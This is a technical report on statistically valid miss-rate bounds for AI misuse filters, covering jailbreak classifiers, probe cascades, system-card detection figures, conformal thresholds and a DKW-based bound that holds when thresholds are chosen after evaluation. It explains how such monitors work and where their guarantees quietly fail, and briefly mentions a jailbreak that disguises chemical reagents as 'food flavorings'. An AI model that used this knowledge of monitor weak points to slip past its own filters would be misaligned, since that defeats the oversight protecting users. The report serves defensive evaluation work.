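# Miss-rate guarantees for AI misuse filters whose threshold is chosen after the evaluation

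## Misuse filters, thresholds and miss rates

A misuse filter is software that checks an AI system's traffic for attempts to use the system for harm, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon or with breaking into a company's network. Training a model to refuse such requests is not enough, because users keep finding *jailbreaks*, prompts that get past the refusals. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) cite this weakness in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* as their reason for working on monitoring at Google DeepMind. The filter gives each input or exchange a suspicion score and flags those that score at or above a threshold the operator picks.

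Some harmful traffic will always score below the filter's threshold. An operator can estimate how much by running the filter on known harmful examples and counting the misses. Statistical theory turns that count into a guarantee, for instance that the filter misses at most 3% of harmful traffic of the same kind, with 95% confidence. The usual guarantee holds only if the operator chose the threshold before seeing the results, but operators often choose it afterwards. A *simultaneous bound* covers every threshold, so it remains valid even then. However, it needs more data, and it relies on assumptions about how the examples arise that real AI traffic may not meet.

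### From input to score to action

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put two classifiers around its model. One scores the user's input. The other scores the model's reply as the model writes it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), this classifier estimates the probability that the full reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off. One crossing is enough, so for counting purposes a reply's score is the highest it reaches at any token.

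A harmful reply can look innocent if the classifier isn't given the prompt. For example, attackers have got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the reply together with the prompt. It does this in two stages to reduce computation. A *probe*, a very small classifier whose input is the internal activations the model computes anyway, scores every exchange. Only exchanges that score above a first threshold go on to a larger classifier, and their final score is 0.55 times the probe's output plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

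A two-stage cascade has two thresholds, and a harmful exchange that scores below the first never reaches the second. If the operator fixes the first threshold, the cascade behaves like a single filter with one threshold left to choose. In this equivalent filter, every exchange that stops at the first stage gets the lowest possible score, and the rest keep their second-stage score.

Operators respond to flags in different ways. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the model, describes classifiers on the model's activations that pause a reply while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. OpenAI also runs a fast topical classifier on all conversations, which passes anything related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity risk to a slower reasoning model that can block the response. OpenAI may review, restrict or ban accounts that accumulate enough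 risk signals. Anthropic handles some topics more mildly in Claude Fable 5, by having a less capable model answer instead. A flag that briefly delays a legitimate user's answer does much less harm than one that blocks it, and operators can set thresholds lower where flags do little harm to legitimate users.

Some filters return a verdict without a numerical score. Kramár's team also tested filters of this kind, which were large language models given a prompt describing the task. These filters have no threshold to adjust, but changing the prompt's wording can similarly trade misses against false alarms. When the team tried nine prompts, the alternatives mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other, and none beat the original on both.

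### Two kinds of error

The *miss rate* is the probability that a harmful example scores below the threshold. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that a benign example scores at or above it. With S for the score and t for the threshold,

M(t) = P(S < t, given that the example is harmful)

F(t) = P(S ≥ t, given that the example is benign).

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for monitors of misbehaviour by AI models themselves, estimates the same two quantities from counts. It divides the number of missed harmful examples by the total number of harmful examples, and the number of flagged benign examples by the total number of benign examples. The table below shows both estimates for an invented filter tested on 500 harmful and 10,000 benign examples.

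| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Benign, flagged | Benign, passed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 495 | 5 | 600 | 9,400 | 1% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 480 | 20 | 150 | 9,850 | 4% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 425 | 75 | 10 | 9,990 | 15% | 0.1% |

Raising the threshold t can only add misses and remove false alarms, so M(t) never falls and F(t) never rises. M(t) is the cumulative distribution of the scores of harmful inputs, and it rises from 0 to 1. The estimate from 500 examples is a step function that approximates M(t), with each example contributing 0.2 percentage points.

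Lowering both error rates requires a better score, but the trade-off also tends to appear between filters. Yang and colleagues compared 22 language models as monitors and found that those with fewer misses generally raised more false alarms.

The miss rate is calculated only from harmful examples, so an operator who added a million harmless conversations to the 500 harmful examples above would learn nothing more about M. Overall accuracy is misleading here. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time but has a miss rate of 100%.

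The flag rate on live traffic is a poor guide to the miss rate. If a share p of traffic is harmful, the flag rate at threshold t is (1 − p)F(t) + p(1 − M(t)), where F(t) is the false-alarm rate and M(t) is the miss rate. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, a filter that catches every harmful request flags about 0.11% of traffic, while a filter that catches none flags about 0.10%.

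Harmful examples are therefore scarce, and their number is the sample size n that matters in the rest of this report. For example, Kramár and colleagues, whose probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, list test data with 33,132 short benign prompts but only 918 short attack prompts and 320 attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

### Independent and exchangeable examples

A count of misses in a sample is evidence about future traffic only under some assumption that links the two. A common one is that the examples are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. For example, an analyst might pick a transcript at random from an archive of a million harmful ones, score it, and put it back before picking again. The first pick doesn't affect the second, and both come from the same archive.

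*Exchangeable* is a weaker condition, which requires only that the joint distribution of the examples be the same in every order. All i.i.d. examples are exchangeable, but exchangeable examples need not be independent. Suppose ten transcripts, three of which score below the threshold, are shuffled and turned over one at a time. Every arrangement of the three misses and seven catches is equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because if the first is a miss, the chance that the second is also a miss drops from 3 in 10 to 2 in 9.

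For a miss rate measured on an evaluation set to carry over to future harmful examples, the harmful examples in the set and those still to come must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A chronological log of one attacker's attempts usually fails this condition. The attacker learns from each block, so later attempts tend to get lower filter scores than earlier ones, and the same scores in reverse order would be much less likely.

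### How developers set thresholds

Anthropic's researchers mostly chose thresholds using benign conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In the invented table, this rule gives a threshold of 0.8 but does not control the miss rate, which is 15% at that threshold. Because the rule uses only benign conversations, all the harmful examples remain available for an unbiased estimate of the miss rate.

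The false-alarm rate was not exactly the same on live traffic. An older system and a newer one, both set to a 0.1% false-alarm rate on WildChat, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic, respectively.

Cunningham and colleagues instead set the threshold for the first stage of one cascade so that it flagged the "vast majority" of examples from internal red-teaming, in which testers attack the system on the company's behalf. They did this because the second stage cannot catch what the first stage misses, while a false alarm at the first stage only adds some computing. With this threshold, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Because the scores of the harmful examples determined the threshold, a miss rate measured on those examples would use the same data to choose the threshold and to evaluate it. The researchers tested the finished cascade with new human red-teaming.

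When Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers, they chose the mixing weight for each pair that gave the fewest successful attacks on the test set, which came from a pool of about 7,000 red-team exchanges. For the best pair, an equal mix did almost as well, so the tuning probably exaggerated that result very little. Still, each weight defines a different score, and a bound that holds for all thresholds on one fixed score does not cover a search over scores.

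Google DeepMind's researchers put a price on each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on a validation set, with weight 5 on misses, 50 on false alarms for ordinary benign prompts, and 2 on false alarms for "hard negatives", benign security questions that resemble attacks. The reasoning was that attacks are rare and that the filter should almost never block an ordinary user. The validation data contained only short attacks and ordinary benign prompts, so in practice the threshold minimised

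(5 × miss rate + 50 × false-alarm rate) / 55.

One percentage point of false alarms counts for as much as ten points of misses. On the invented table the three thresholds score 5.5%, 1.7% and 1.5%, so the rule selects 0.8, the same threshold as the WildChat rule. An operator who wanted to miss no more than 5% of harmful examples would choose 0.5 and accept fifteen times as many false alarms. These operators have different goals, and none of them is making a mistake. An operator may well change goals after seeing the table.

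The researchers also made the validation set different from the test set, so that they would not tune the threshold to the distribution on which they reported results. For example, the ordinary benign prompts in the test set were all about coding, while none in the validation set were. The probe they selected missed 8.58% of short attack prompts in the test set, and a much larger share of some less familiar kinds of attack. Because they chose the threshold without using the test data, 8.58% is a fair estimate of its miss rate on that kind of short prompt, but this method does not let the operator choose the miss rate.

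Kramár and colleagues did not keep threshold selection entirely separate from the test data. To compare cascades, in which the probe settles the clear cases and a large language model decides the rest, they swept the thresholds directly over the test data. They defend this by noting that they varied only one parameter, which does leave much less room for overfitting than varying a hundred. But the lowest point on a noisy curve still tends to lie below the true value, by an amount that depends on the number of examples. A simultaneous bound quantifies the allowance that such a sweep requires.

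### Detection figures in system cards

A filter's *recall* is the share of harmful examples it flags, or 1 minus its miss rate, and the natural place to look for it is the developer's system card. OpenAI built the test set for the GPT-6 Astra monitor from borderline or plausibly dangerous cases in production traffic, conversations that its investigators particularly wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not found in production traffic. Subject experts checked the examples. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting miss rate applies only to that mix of examples, and there is no reason to expect attackers to send requests in the same proportions.

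OpenAI also reports an outside test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk. The safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. The figures for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol were 66.2% and 99%, so the newer system stopped more harmful requests but also more benign ones. These percentages cover the model and its safeguards together, so a harmful request that the model itself declined counts as a success even if no filter would have flagged it. OpenAI's summary doesn't give the number of requests, any intervals for the percentages, or when the company fixed its thresholds.

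The card does report intervals elsewhere. On a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, with no filter running, the older GPT-5.5 Thinking refused 57.0%, with a 95% interval from 51.9% to 62.1%. About 360 independent prompts would produce an interval of that width.

The problem of joint figures predates this card. Sharma and colleagues report that their guarded system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, against 14% for the model alone. The model alone let 86% through and the guarded system let under 5% through, so the classifiers missed at most about 6% of the attempts that the model would not have refused on its own.

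Anthropic's public statements about its 2026 models mostly concern false alarms. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, announced an update that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. A higher threshold, a retrained classifier or a narrower definition of harm could each produce such a drop, with very different effects on misses. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" because of the model's stronger cyber capabilities, and accepted that its classifiers would continue to block some benign uses. Operators evidently keep adjusting operating points after launch in response to what they see.

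One older figure comes closer to a filter's own recall. According to AI Lab Watch's newsletter article *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI reported 84% on one test set for the misuse monitor in that product, which it released in 2025. If that figure is recall, the miss rate was 16%, and the uncertainty in that estimate depends on how many harmful examples the set contained. A 95% interval for the miss rate would run from about 9% to 25% with 100 harmful examples, and from about 14% to 18% with 1,000. Both intervals assume that nobody chose the threshold using those same examples.

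## The guarantee for a level fixed in advance, and how a later choice breaks it

An operator who wants to miss at most 5% of harmful traffic can set the threshold from the scores of known harmful examples. The method, *split conformal prediction*, uses only the order of the scores, so it works for any filter. It is called "split" because it sets the threshold on separate data from the data that trained the filter. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits this version to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and co-authors, and relates it to Wilks's work on tolerance regions in the early 1940s.

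### Setting the threshold by rank

The operator scores n harmful examples that played no part in training and sorts the scores from lowest to highest, S₍₁₎ to S₍ₙ₎. For a target level α, the operator computes

k = α(n + 1), rounded down,

and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, t = S₍ₖ₎. Since the filter flags everything at or above t, it misses k − 1 of the evaluation examples.

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) explains the guarantee by ranks. Suppose a new harmful example is exchangeable with the other n and no two scores are equal. The new score is then equally likely to fall in any of n + 1 positions, from below all the old scores to above them all. Exactly k of those positions lie below S₍ₖ₎, so the filter misses the new example with probability k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

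With n = 1,000 and α = 5%, α(n + 1) is 50.05, so k is 50. The threshold is the 50th lowest score, so the filter misses 49 of the 1,000 examples. The chance of missing the next one is 50/1,001, or just under 5%.

The threshold here comes from the evaluation data, but the guarantee still holds because the operator chose the 50th score beforehand and the data only supplied its value. The operator must fix the level α, and with it the rank k, before seeing the data. This is why statisticians call the result a *fixed-level guarantee*.

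### The true miss rate after one evaluation

The figure of just under 5% is an average over many hypothetical evaluations. An operator runs one evaluation and keeps the resulting threshold for months. If the evaluation set happened to contain unusually easy attacks, the threshold will be too high, and the filter will miss more than 5% of attacks for as long as the operator uses that threshold.

The size of this risk has an exact formula if the examples are i.i.d. and have no ties. Replace each score Sᵢ by Uᵢ = M(Sᵢ), the share of harmful traffic that scores lower. Whatever the filter, these new numbers are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, a fact that Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2024), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, treat as well known. The true miss rate at the threshold, M(t), is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. For it to equal u, k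 − 1 of the numbers must fall below u, one at u, and n − k above, which gives a density proportional to

uᵏ⁻¹(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

This is the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), which agrees with the rank argument. For n = 1,000 and k = 50, its standard deviation is 0.69 percentage points, and about nine evaluations in ten would produce a true miss rate between 3.9% and 6.2%.

The k-th smallest number exceeds α exactly when fewer than k of the n numbers fall at or below α. That is a binomial probability:

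P(M(t) > α) = the sum, for j from 0 to k − 1, of C(n, j) αʲ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. With n = 1,000, k = 50 and α = 5% it comes to 48%. The operator asked for a miss rate of at most 5% and gets a worse one in almost half of all evaluations.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) found the same thing by simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 points from two overlapping bell curves, and set the threshold in each so that the observed rate of the more serious error was at most 5%. The true rate was below 5% in only about half of the data sets. Cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

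More data narrows the spread of the true miss rate around 5% but leaves the chance of exceeding 5% near one half. Marques calculates that the true rate will fall within one percentage point of a 5% target in 95% of evaluations if n is at least 1,806, and within half a point if n is at least 7,278. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a tutorial, recommends about 1,000 examples for most purposes. Whether that is enough for a misuse filter depends on the target, because with 1,000 examples the standard deviation of the true miss rate is about a seventh of a 5% target but almost a third of a 1% target.

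### A guarantee with stated confidence

To be 95% confident that the true miss rate is at most 5%, the operator lowers k until the binomial probability above is at most the failure probability δ, here also 5%. With 1,000 examples, this gives k = 39. The filter may then miss at most 38 of the evaluation examples, and the chance that its true miss rate exceeds 5% is 4.4%. At k = 40, that chance would be 6.0%. Tong and colleagues proposed this calculation as a wrapper for any classifier that produces scores, and in their simulation it kept the true error below 5% with the guaranteed probability.

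A simpler formula comes from *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, which shows that the chance of exceeding the nominal level by Δ or more is at most exp(−2nΔ²). For n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, this requires a margin of 3.9 percentage points, so the operator must aim for a miss rate of 1.1% to be confident that it does not exceed 5%. This margin is larger than necessary for small miss rates because the formula allows for as much random variation as a rate near 50% would show. The table compares the rules.

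| Rule, with n = 1,000 and a 5% target | k | Misses in evaluation set | Average true miss rate | Chance that true miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed miss rate at most 5% | 51 | 50 | 5.1% | 54% |
| Conformal, guarantee on average | 50 | 49 | 5.0% | 48% |
| 95% confidence, exact binomial | 39 | 38 | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| 95% confidence, simple formula | 11 | 10 | 1.1% | below one in a billion |

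The conformal correction changes the naive rule in the first row by a single rank. This corrects the average miss rate but does very little for an operator who needs confidence in one particular threshold.

The most cautious threshold that the scores can supply is the lowest of them, with k = 1 and no misses at all. Its true miss rate exceeds α only if all n uniform numbers do, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Confidence 1 − δ is therefore possible only if

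n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For α = δ = 5% this gives 59 harmful examples. At the same confidence, a 1% target needs 299 and a 0.1% target needs 2,995, and in each case the filter must catch every one. The guarantee on average needs only 19 examples for a 5% target. An operator with fewer than 59 harmful examples can still have 95% confidence in a 5% limit by flagging everything.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) was limited by this minimum when calibrating monitors for AI agents. Gao wanted to limit false alarms, so the scarce examples were benign ones, but the calculation is the same. One benchmark of web-browsing tasks had only 23 independent benign units. With the threshold at the highest of their scores, Gao could have certified a false-alarm rate of about 12%, above both of Gao's targets, 5% and 10%. Gao therefore set no threshold and reported an abstention. A reported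 false-alarm rate of zero would have been accurate but useless, because a monitor without a threshold never raises an alarm.

A guarantee that holds with a stated confidence also needs a stronger assumption than exchangeability. For example, an operator could shuffle ten transcripts with different scores and set the threshold at the lowest score among the first nine. The filter then misses the tenth only if it has the lowest score of all ten, which happens in one shuffle out of ten, matching the guarantee on average. But the first nine transcripts determine which one is left, so the chance of missing it, given those nine, is either 0 or 1. It is 1 in a tenth of shuffles, so no limit below 100% can hold with 95% confidence, which allows the limit to fail in at most 5% of shuffles.

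This failure occurs because the transcripts run out. Marques proves that the Beta distribution does describe the long-run share of misses in an infinite exchangeable sequence. By de Finetti's theorem, such a sequence behaves like i.i.d. draws from a single distribution chosen at random at the start. A filter that faces a long stream of attacks is closer to this case than to the ten transcripts, provided the evaluation examples belong to the same exchangeable stream.

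### Tied scores

Filters built from prompted language models often return only a few distinct scores, so many examples tie. The rule still works, because a miss requires a score strictly below the threshold. The filter therefore flags every example tied with S₍ₖ₎, and ties can only make the true miss rate lower than the Beta distribution predicts.

The drawback is that the operator has fewer miss rates to choose from. Suppose 3% of harmful examples score 0 and another 9% score 0.1. A threshold of 0.1 misses 3% and the next one up misses 12%, so an operator with a 5% target has to use 0.1 and accept more false alarms than a 5% miss rate would bring.

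In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on phishing filters with a target of 1% for false alarms. When asked for the probability that an email was phishing, Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different values. A threshold tuned in the ordinary way on validation data produced 4.0% false alarms on the test emails. The conformal threshold reduced this to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o gave ten different values, and the conformal threshold cut its recall from 88.7% to 56.4%. When the researchers switched GPT-4o to randomised answers and averaged three per email, it produced 105 distinct scores, and recall rose to 73.2% with false alarms still within the target.

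Sampling error cannot explain the fourfold overshoot, so the overshoot is weaker evidence for conformal thresholds than it appears. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, enough to measure a 1% rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point. Ordinary tuning probably placed the threshold at a score that many emails shared and flagged all of them. With BERT, a small model that gave 1,176 distinct scores, ordinary tuning also met the target, at 0.8% compared with 0.6% for the conformal threshold.

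### Two examples, two thresholds and an 8.9% failure rate

Every probability so far applies to a single rank chosen in advance. An operator could instead compute a 95% bound for each rank and choose a rank after seeing them all. The smallest possible evaluation set, which has two harmful examples, shows what goes wrong.

The threshold can be set at either of the two examples' scores. At the lower score, the filter misses neither example, and at the higher score, it misses the lower-scoring one. The true miss rates at these thresholds are the smaller and the larger of two uniform random numbers.

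At the lower threshold, the miss rate exceeds a value b only if both numbers do, which has probability (1 − b)². Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper bound of 1 − √0.05, or 77.6%. At the higher threshold, the miss rate exceeds b if at least one number does, which has probability 1 − b². Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of √0.95, or 97.5%. Each is a correct 95% bound, though too high to justify deploying a filter.

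Both bounds hold if the larger number is at most 0.975 and the smaller is at most 0.776. The probability of this is

0.975² − (0.975 − 0.776)² = 0.950 − 0.039 = 0.911,

so at least one bound is false in 8.9% of evaluations. The figure is a little under 10% because both bounds fail together in 1.1% of them.

Even an operator who cannot see which bound is false, and who chooses a threshold for an innocent reason, can have the full 8.9% chance of quoting a false bound. If harmful scores are uniform between 0 and 1, an operator who dislikes false alarms might take the threshold that catches both examples when it is at least 0.776, and otherwise give up one example to get a higher threshold. This seems a reasonable compromise. But whenever the lower score is above 0.776, the operator picks the lower threshold and its bound is false. Otherwise the operator picks the higher threshold, whose bound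 is false whenever the higher score is above 0.975. Together, these cases make the quoted bound false in 8.9% of evaluations.

### Why more data makes the problem worse

With more examples, each bound gets tighter, but there are more of them to fail. Weine, McPeek and Abney (2021), in *Application of Equal Local Levels to Improve Q-Q Plot Testing Bands*, deal with the same problem in Q–Q plots, graphs that compare a ranked sample with a theoretical distribution. If each ranked value has its own 5% test, the chance that at least one test fails is far above 5%. To keep the overall chance at δ with two-sided tests, each test may fail with a probability of only about

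−log(1 − δ) / (2 log n · log log n)

when n is very large. A corrected version of the formula gives roughly 0.1% per rank for n = 1,000 and δ = 5%. The permitted rate shrinks towards zero as n grows, whatever δ is. If each rank keeps its 5% failure rate instead, the chance of at least one failure must eventually pass any value of δ below 1, which means that it tends to 1.

Upper bounds alone behave the same way, because bounds at widely separated ranks fail almost independently. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (2021) illustrates this weak dependence between distant points on the observed cumulative curve. In a large sample, the miss rate at the 100th lowest score is the sum of 100 small gaps between neighbouring uniform numbers, and the miss rate at the lowest score is the first of those gaps. The first gap therefore accounts for only about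 1% of the variance at rank 100, and the first 100 gaps account for about 1% of the variance at rank 10,000. A larger sample contains more of these widely separated ranks, and each adds a nearly independent 5% chance of failure.

The growth is slow because the number of well-separated ranks rises only with the logarithm of n. Naming a short list of candidate thresholds before the evaluation also limits the chance of a false bound. If the operator names three and computes a 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is false is at most 15%, no matter how the operator then chooses among them.

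### Which late choices do harm

The guarantee still holds for a threshold chosen after the evaluation if the harmful scores had no influence on the choice. The WildChat rule, a 0.1% limit on false alarms, meets this condition. It gave a threshold of 0.8 in the invented table, where 75 misses in 500 put the exact 95% upper bound on the miss rate at 17.9%. That bound remains valid even if the operator first tried a dozen false-alarm limits on the benign data, because those trials did not use the harmful scores. The guarantee also holds for a threshold tuned on separate harmful examples, such as the validation sets that Kramár and colleagues used.

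The benign and harmful sets have to be independent. If the benign set consists of harmless rewrites of the attacks in the evaluation set, its scores carry information about the scores of those attacks. The operator also has to keep the threshold after seeing the result. An operator who finds 17.9% too high and moves the threshold to 0.5 has used the harmful data to choose it.

The guarantee breaks when the operator picks the level after seeing the miss curve. Suppose an operator planned on a 5% limit. At a threshold of 0.5, the invented filter missed 20 of 500, and the 95% upper bound is 5.8%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 reduces the bound to 2.1% but quadruples the false alarms. The operator decides that 6% is acceptable, keeps 0.5, and reports a miss rate of at most 5.8% with 95% confidence. But that confidence applies to a threshold fixed in advance. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in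 *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, identify this as selection bias and state that the guarantee no longer holds when the level depends on the data. They replace it with a bound that holds at all levels at once. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) similarly concludes that when decision-makers inspect an estimated trade-off curve before choosing a point on it, the estimate at that point may no longer be conservative. Procedures that fix the target in advance and use the data only to choose the threshold avoid the problem, but they would not let this operator move from 5% to 6%.

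Even specialists can easily make this mistake. Tong and colleagues recommend using a plot of their bounds to choose α "in a data adaptive way". In one application, the error to avoid was failing to predict a state-led mass killing. They used the plot to pick 20% as a reasonable limit on that error with 90% confidence, given the false alarms that political scientists might tolerate. But they compute the bound separately for each rank, so the 90% applies only to a limit chosen before anyone saw the plot.

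Choosing among filters can break even the guarantee on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* sets a version of this as an exercise, in which an analyst keeps whichever of two models had the lower error on the calibration data. For misuse filters, suppose that two filters have the same true error rates at every threshold but make independent mistakes. The operator finds the conformal threshold for each from 1,000 examples, with k = 50, and deploys the filter with the higher threshold because it will raise fewer false alarms. That filter also has the higher true miss rate. The average miss rate rises from 5.0% to about 5.4%, and the chance of exceeding 5% rises from 48% to 73%. With k = 39, the chance of exceeding 5% rises from 4.4% to 8.5%. Real filters usually share some of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but operators may also compare many more than two.

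Changing the evaluation set after seeing the results is worse than any of these, because correcting for the number of thresholds cannot fix it. Suppose reviewers recheck the 20 examples that the invented filter missed at 0.5 and decide that 10 of them were not really harmful. The miss rate drops from 4% (20 in 500) to about 2% (10 in 490). If the reviewers had applied the same standard to the 480 examples that the filter caught and rejected half of those too, the rate would still be 4% (10 in 250). Correcting labels is legitimate, but reviewers must check both caught and missed examples, preferably without knowing which are which.

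Retraining on the missed examples has a similar effect. The new filter will probably catch those 20, and the evaluation will show almost no misses, while the miss rate on attacks that nobody collected may have hardly changed. Bista and colleagues prescribe a fixed order: train, validate, freeze the filter, set the threshold on fresh data, deploy. Any update to the filter restarts the sequence with new calibration examples. Cunningham and colleagues separated their red-team data strictly, testing only on exchanges from people whose attacks had never entered the training set. One person's attacks tend to resemble each other, so holding out individual exchanges would have left near-copies in both the training and test sets.

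An evaluation set can also be biased before anyone looks at a result. Bista and colleagues point out that confirmed legitimate emails are not a random sample, because each was confirmed through some review process. Confirmed attacks are not a random sample either. If an operator knows of them mainly because an earlier version of the filter flagged them, the set will contain few of the attacks that this filter tends to miss, and the measured miss rate will be too low at every threshold.

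Gao left a test set unchanged even though it had too few cases to support the result. Before running the test, Gao had required at least 40 cases with an unsafe action on one benchmark, and the test produced 38. Two more would have been easy to generate, but Gao added none, kept the failed runs in the record, and labelled the result as having insufficient support.

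## A miss-rate bound that holds at every threshold

Sarkar and Kuchibhotla's bound for conformal prediction holds at all levels at once. It also applies to misuse filters because the miss rate M(t) is the cumulative distribution of the harmful scores. Statisticians have known since the 1950s how large the maximum gap between a sample's cumulative distribution and the true one is likely to be. A limit on that gap limits the error in the observed miss rate at every threshold.

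### One margin for the whole curve

Let M̂(t) be the observed miss rate, which is the share of the n harmful evaluation examples that score below t. If the examples are i.i.d., then with probability at least 1 − δ,

M(t) ≤ M̂(t) + ε for every t, where ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

and ln is the natural logarithm. The operator adds the same margin, ε, to the observed miss rate at every threshold. At 95% confidence the margin is 8.7 percentage points with 200 harmful examples, 3.9 points with 1,000 and 1.2 points with 10,000. Halving it takes four times as much data.

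For the invented filter with 500 harmful examples, the margin is 5.5 percentage points. The table compares the resulting bounds with exact binomial bounds, which are valid only for a threshold chosen without looking at the harmful examples' scores.

| Threshold | Misses out of 500 | Observed miss rate | 95% bound, threshold chosen in advance | 95% bound, any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 1% | 2.1% | 6.5% |
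| 0.5 | 20 | 4% | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| 0.8 | 75 | 15% | 17.9% | 20.5% |

The operator who looked at the miss curve, kept 0.5 and reported at most 5.8% should have reported at most 9.5%.

The simple formula for a single threshold fixed in advance also gave a margin of 3.9 points for 1,000 examples, and the two margins are identical for every n and δ. An operator who uses the simple formula can therefore choose the threshold after the evaluation without increasing the margin. The margin is larger only when compared with the one from the exact binomial calculation.

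### The inequality behind the margin

The margin comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1956 that the probability that a sample's cumulative curve exceeds the true curve by more than ε at some point is at most C exp(−2nε²), for a constant C they did not determine. Birnbaum and McCarty conjectured two years later that C could be 1. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, proved this whenever exp(−2nε²) is at most one half, and showed that no smaller constant works. The constant is 2 for gaps in either direction.

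That inequality covers the case where the sample curve lies above the true curve. An operator worries about the opposite case, where the observed miss rate is lower than the true rate. Reversing the sign of every score turns one case into the other, so the same constant applies.

The bound at every threshold follows in a few steps. Suppose first that scores never tie. The numbers Uᵢ = M(Sᵢ) are then uniform between 0 and 1, as before. At a threshold whose true miss rate is u, the observed miss rate is the share of these numbers below u. The largest shortfall of the observed curve below the true one is therefore the largest value of

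u − (share of the Uᵢ below u),

and its distribution depends only on n. By the DKW inequality, it exceeds ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin. In every evaluation where the shortfall stays within ε, the bound is true at all thresholds, including whichever one the operator ends up with.

With two harmful examples, separate 95% bounds gave an 8.9% chance that at least one was false. The DKW margin for n = 2 is 86.5 points, which raises the bound at the lower score from 77.6% to 86.5% and the bound at the higher score to 100%, which cannot be false. A bound is now false only if both uniform numbers exceed 0.865, which has a 1.8% chance.

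Massart's restriction to probabilities of at most one half does not affect an operator who wants 95% confidence. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) removes this restriction and replaces a long, technical argument with a much shorter one. *An Elementary Proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart Inequality* (Le Boudec, 2026) further simplifies the proof of the original result.

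Removing Massart's restriction does help with evaluation sets built from quotas, which are common. A developer might collect 600 requests for help with cyberattacks and 400 about chemical weapons. Even if each request is drawn independently from its own pool, the 1,000 scores do not all come from one distribution. *Confidence envelopes for the false discoveries with heterogeneous data* (2026) proves a version of the inequality for independent scores with different distributions. In this example, it bounds the average miss rate on a 60/40 mix of the two kinds of request. The limit on the failure probability grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, which raises the margin for 1,000 examples from 3.9 to 4.5 points. The proof depends on the one-sided inequality without Massart's restriction, and before Reeve's result the factor would have been twice as large.

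The independence assumption is harder to drop. If the scores are only exchangeable, a related method bounds the share of misses in a finite batch of future traffic.

### From prediction sets to filters

Sarkar and Kuchibhotla state their result for prediction sets. A conformal method gives each input a set of labels that might be correct, and the level α is the accepted chance that the set leaves out the true label. In their example, an analyst starts with 95% sets in a two-class problem and finds that most contain both classes. Such sets are of little use, so the analyst wants to try 80% instead.

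For a misuse filter, the two labels are "harmful" and "benign". The filter flags an input whenever the input's prediction set contains "harmful", so a miss is a harmful input whose set omits that label. Conformal methods usually use a score that is high when a label fits badly. A suspicion score is high when "harmful" fits well, so the conformal score for "harmful" is the suspicion score with its sign reversed. The upper tail of the conformal score is therefore the lower tail of the suspicion score, where the misses are.

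In these terms, the procedure has the following steps:

1. Score n harmful examples that played no part in training, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Compute the margin ε for a failure probability δ fixed in advance.
3. For each level α from ε upwards, round n(α − ε) down to a whole number, add 1 to get k, and list S₍ₖ₎ as the threshold for that level. For any lower level, flag everything.
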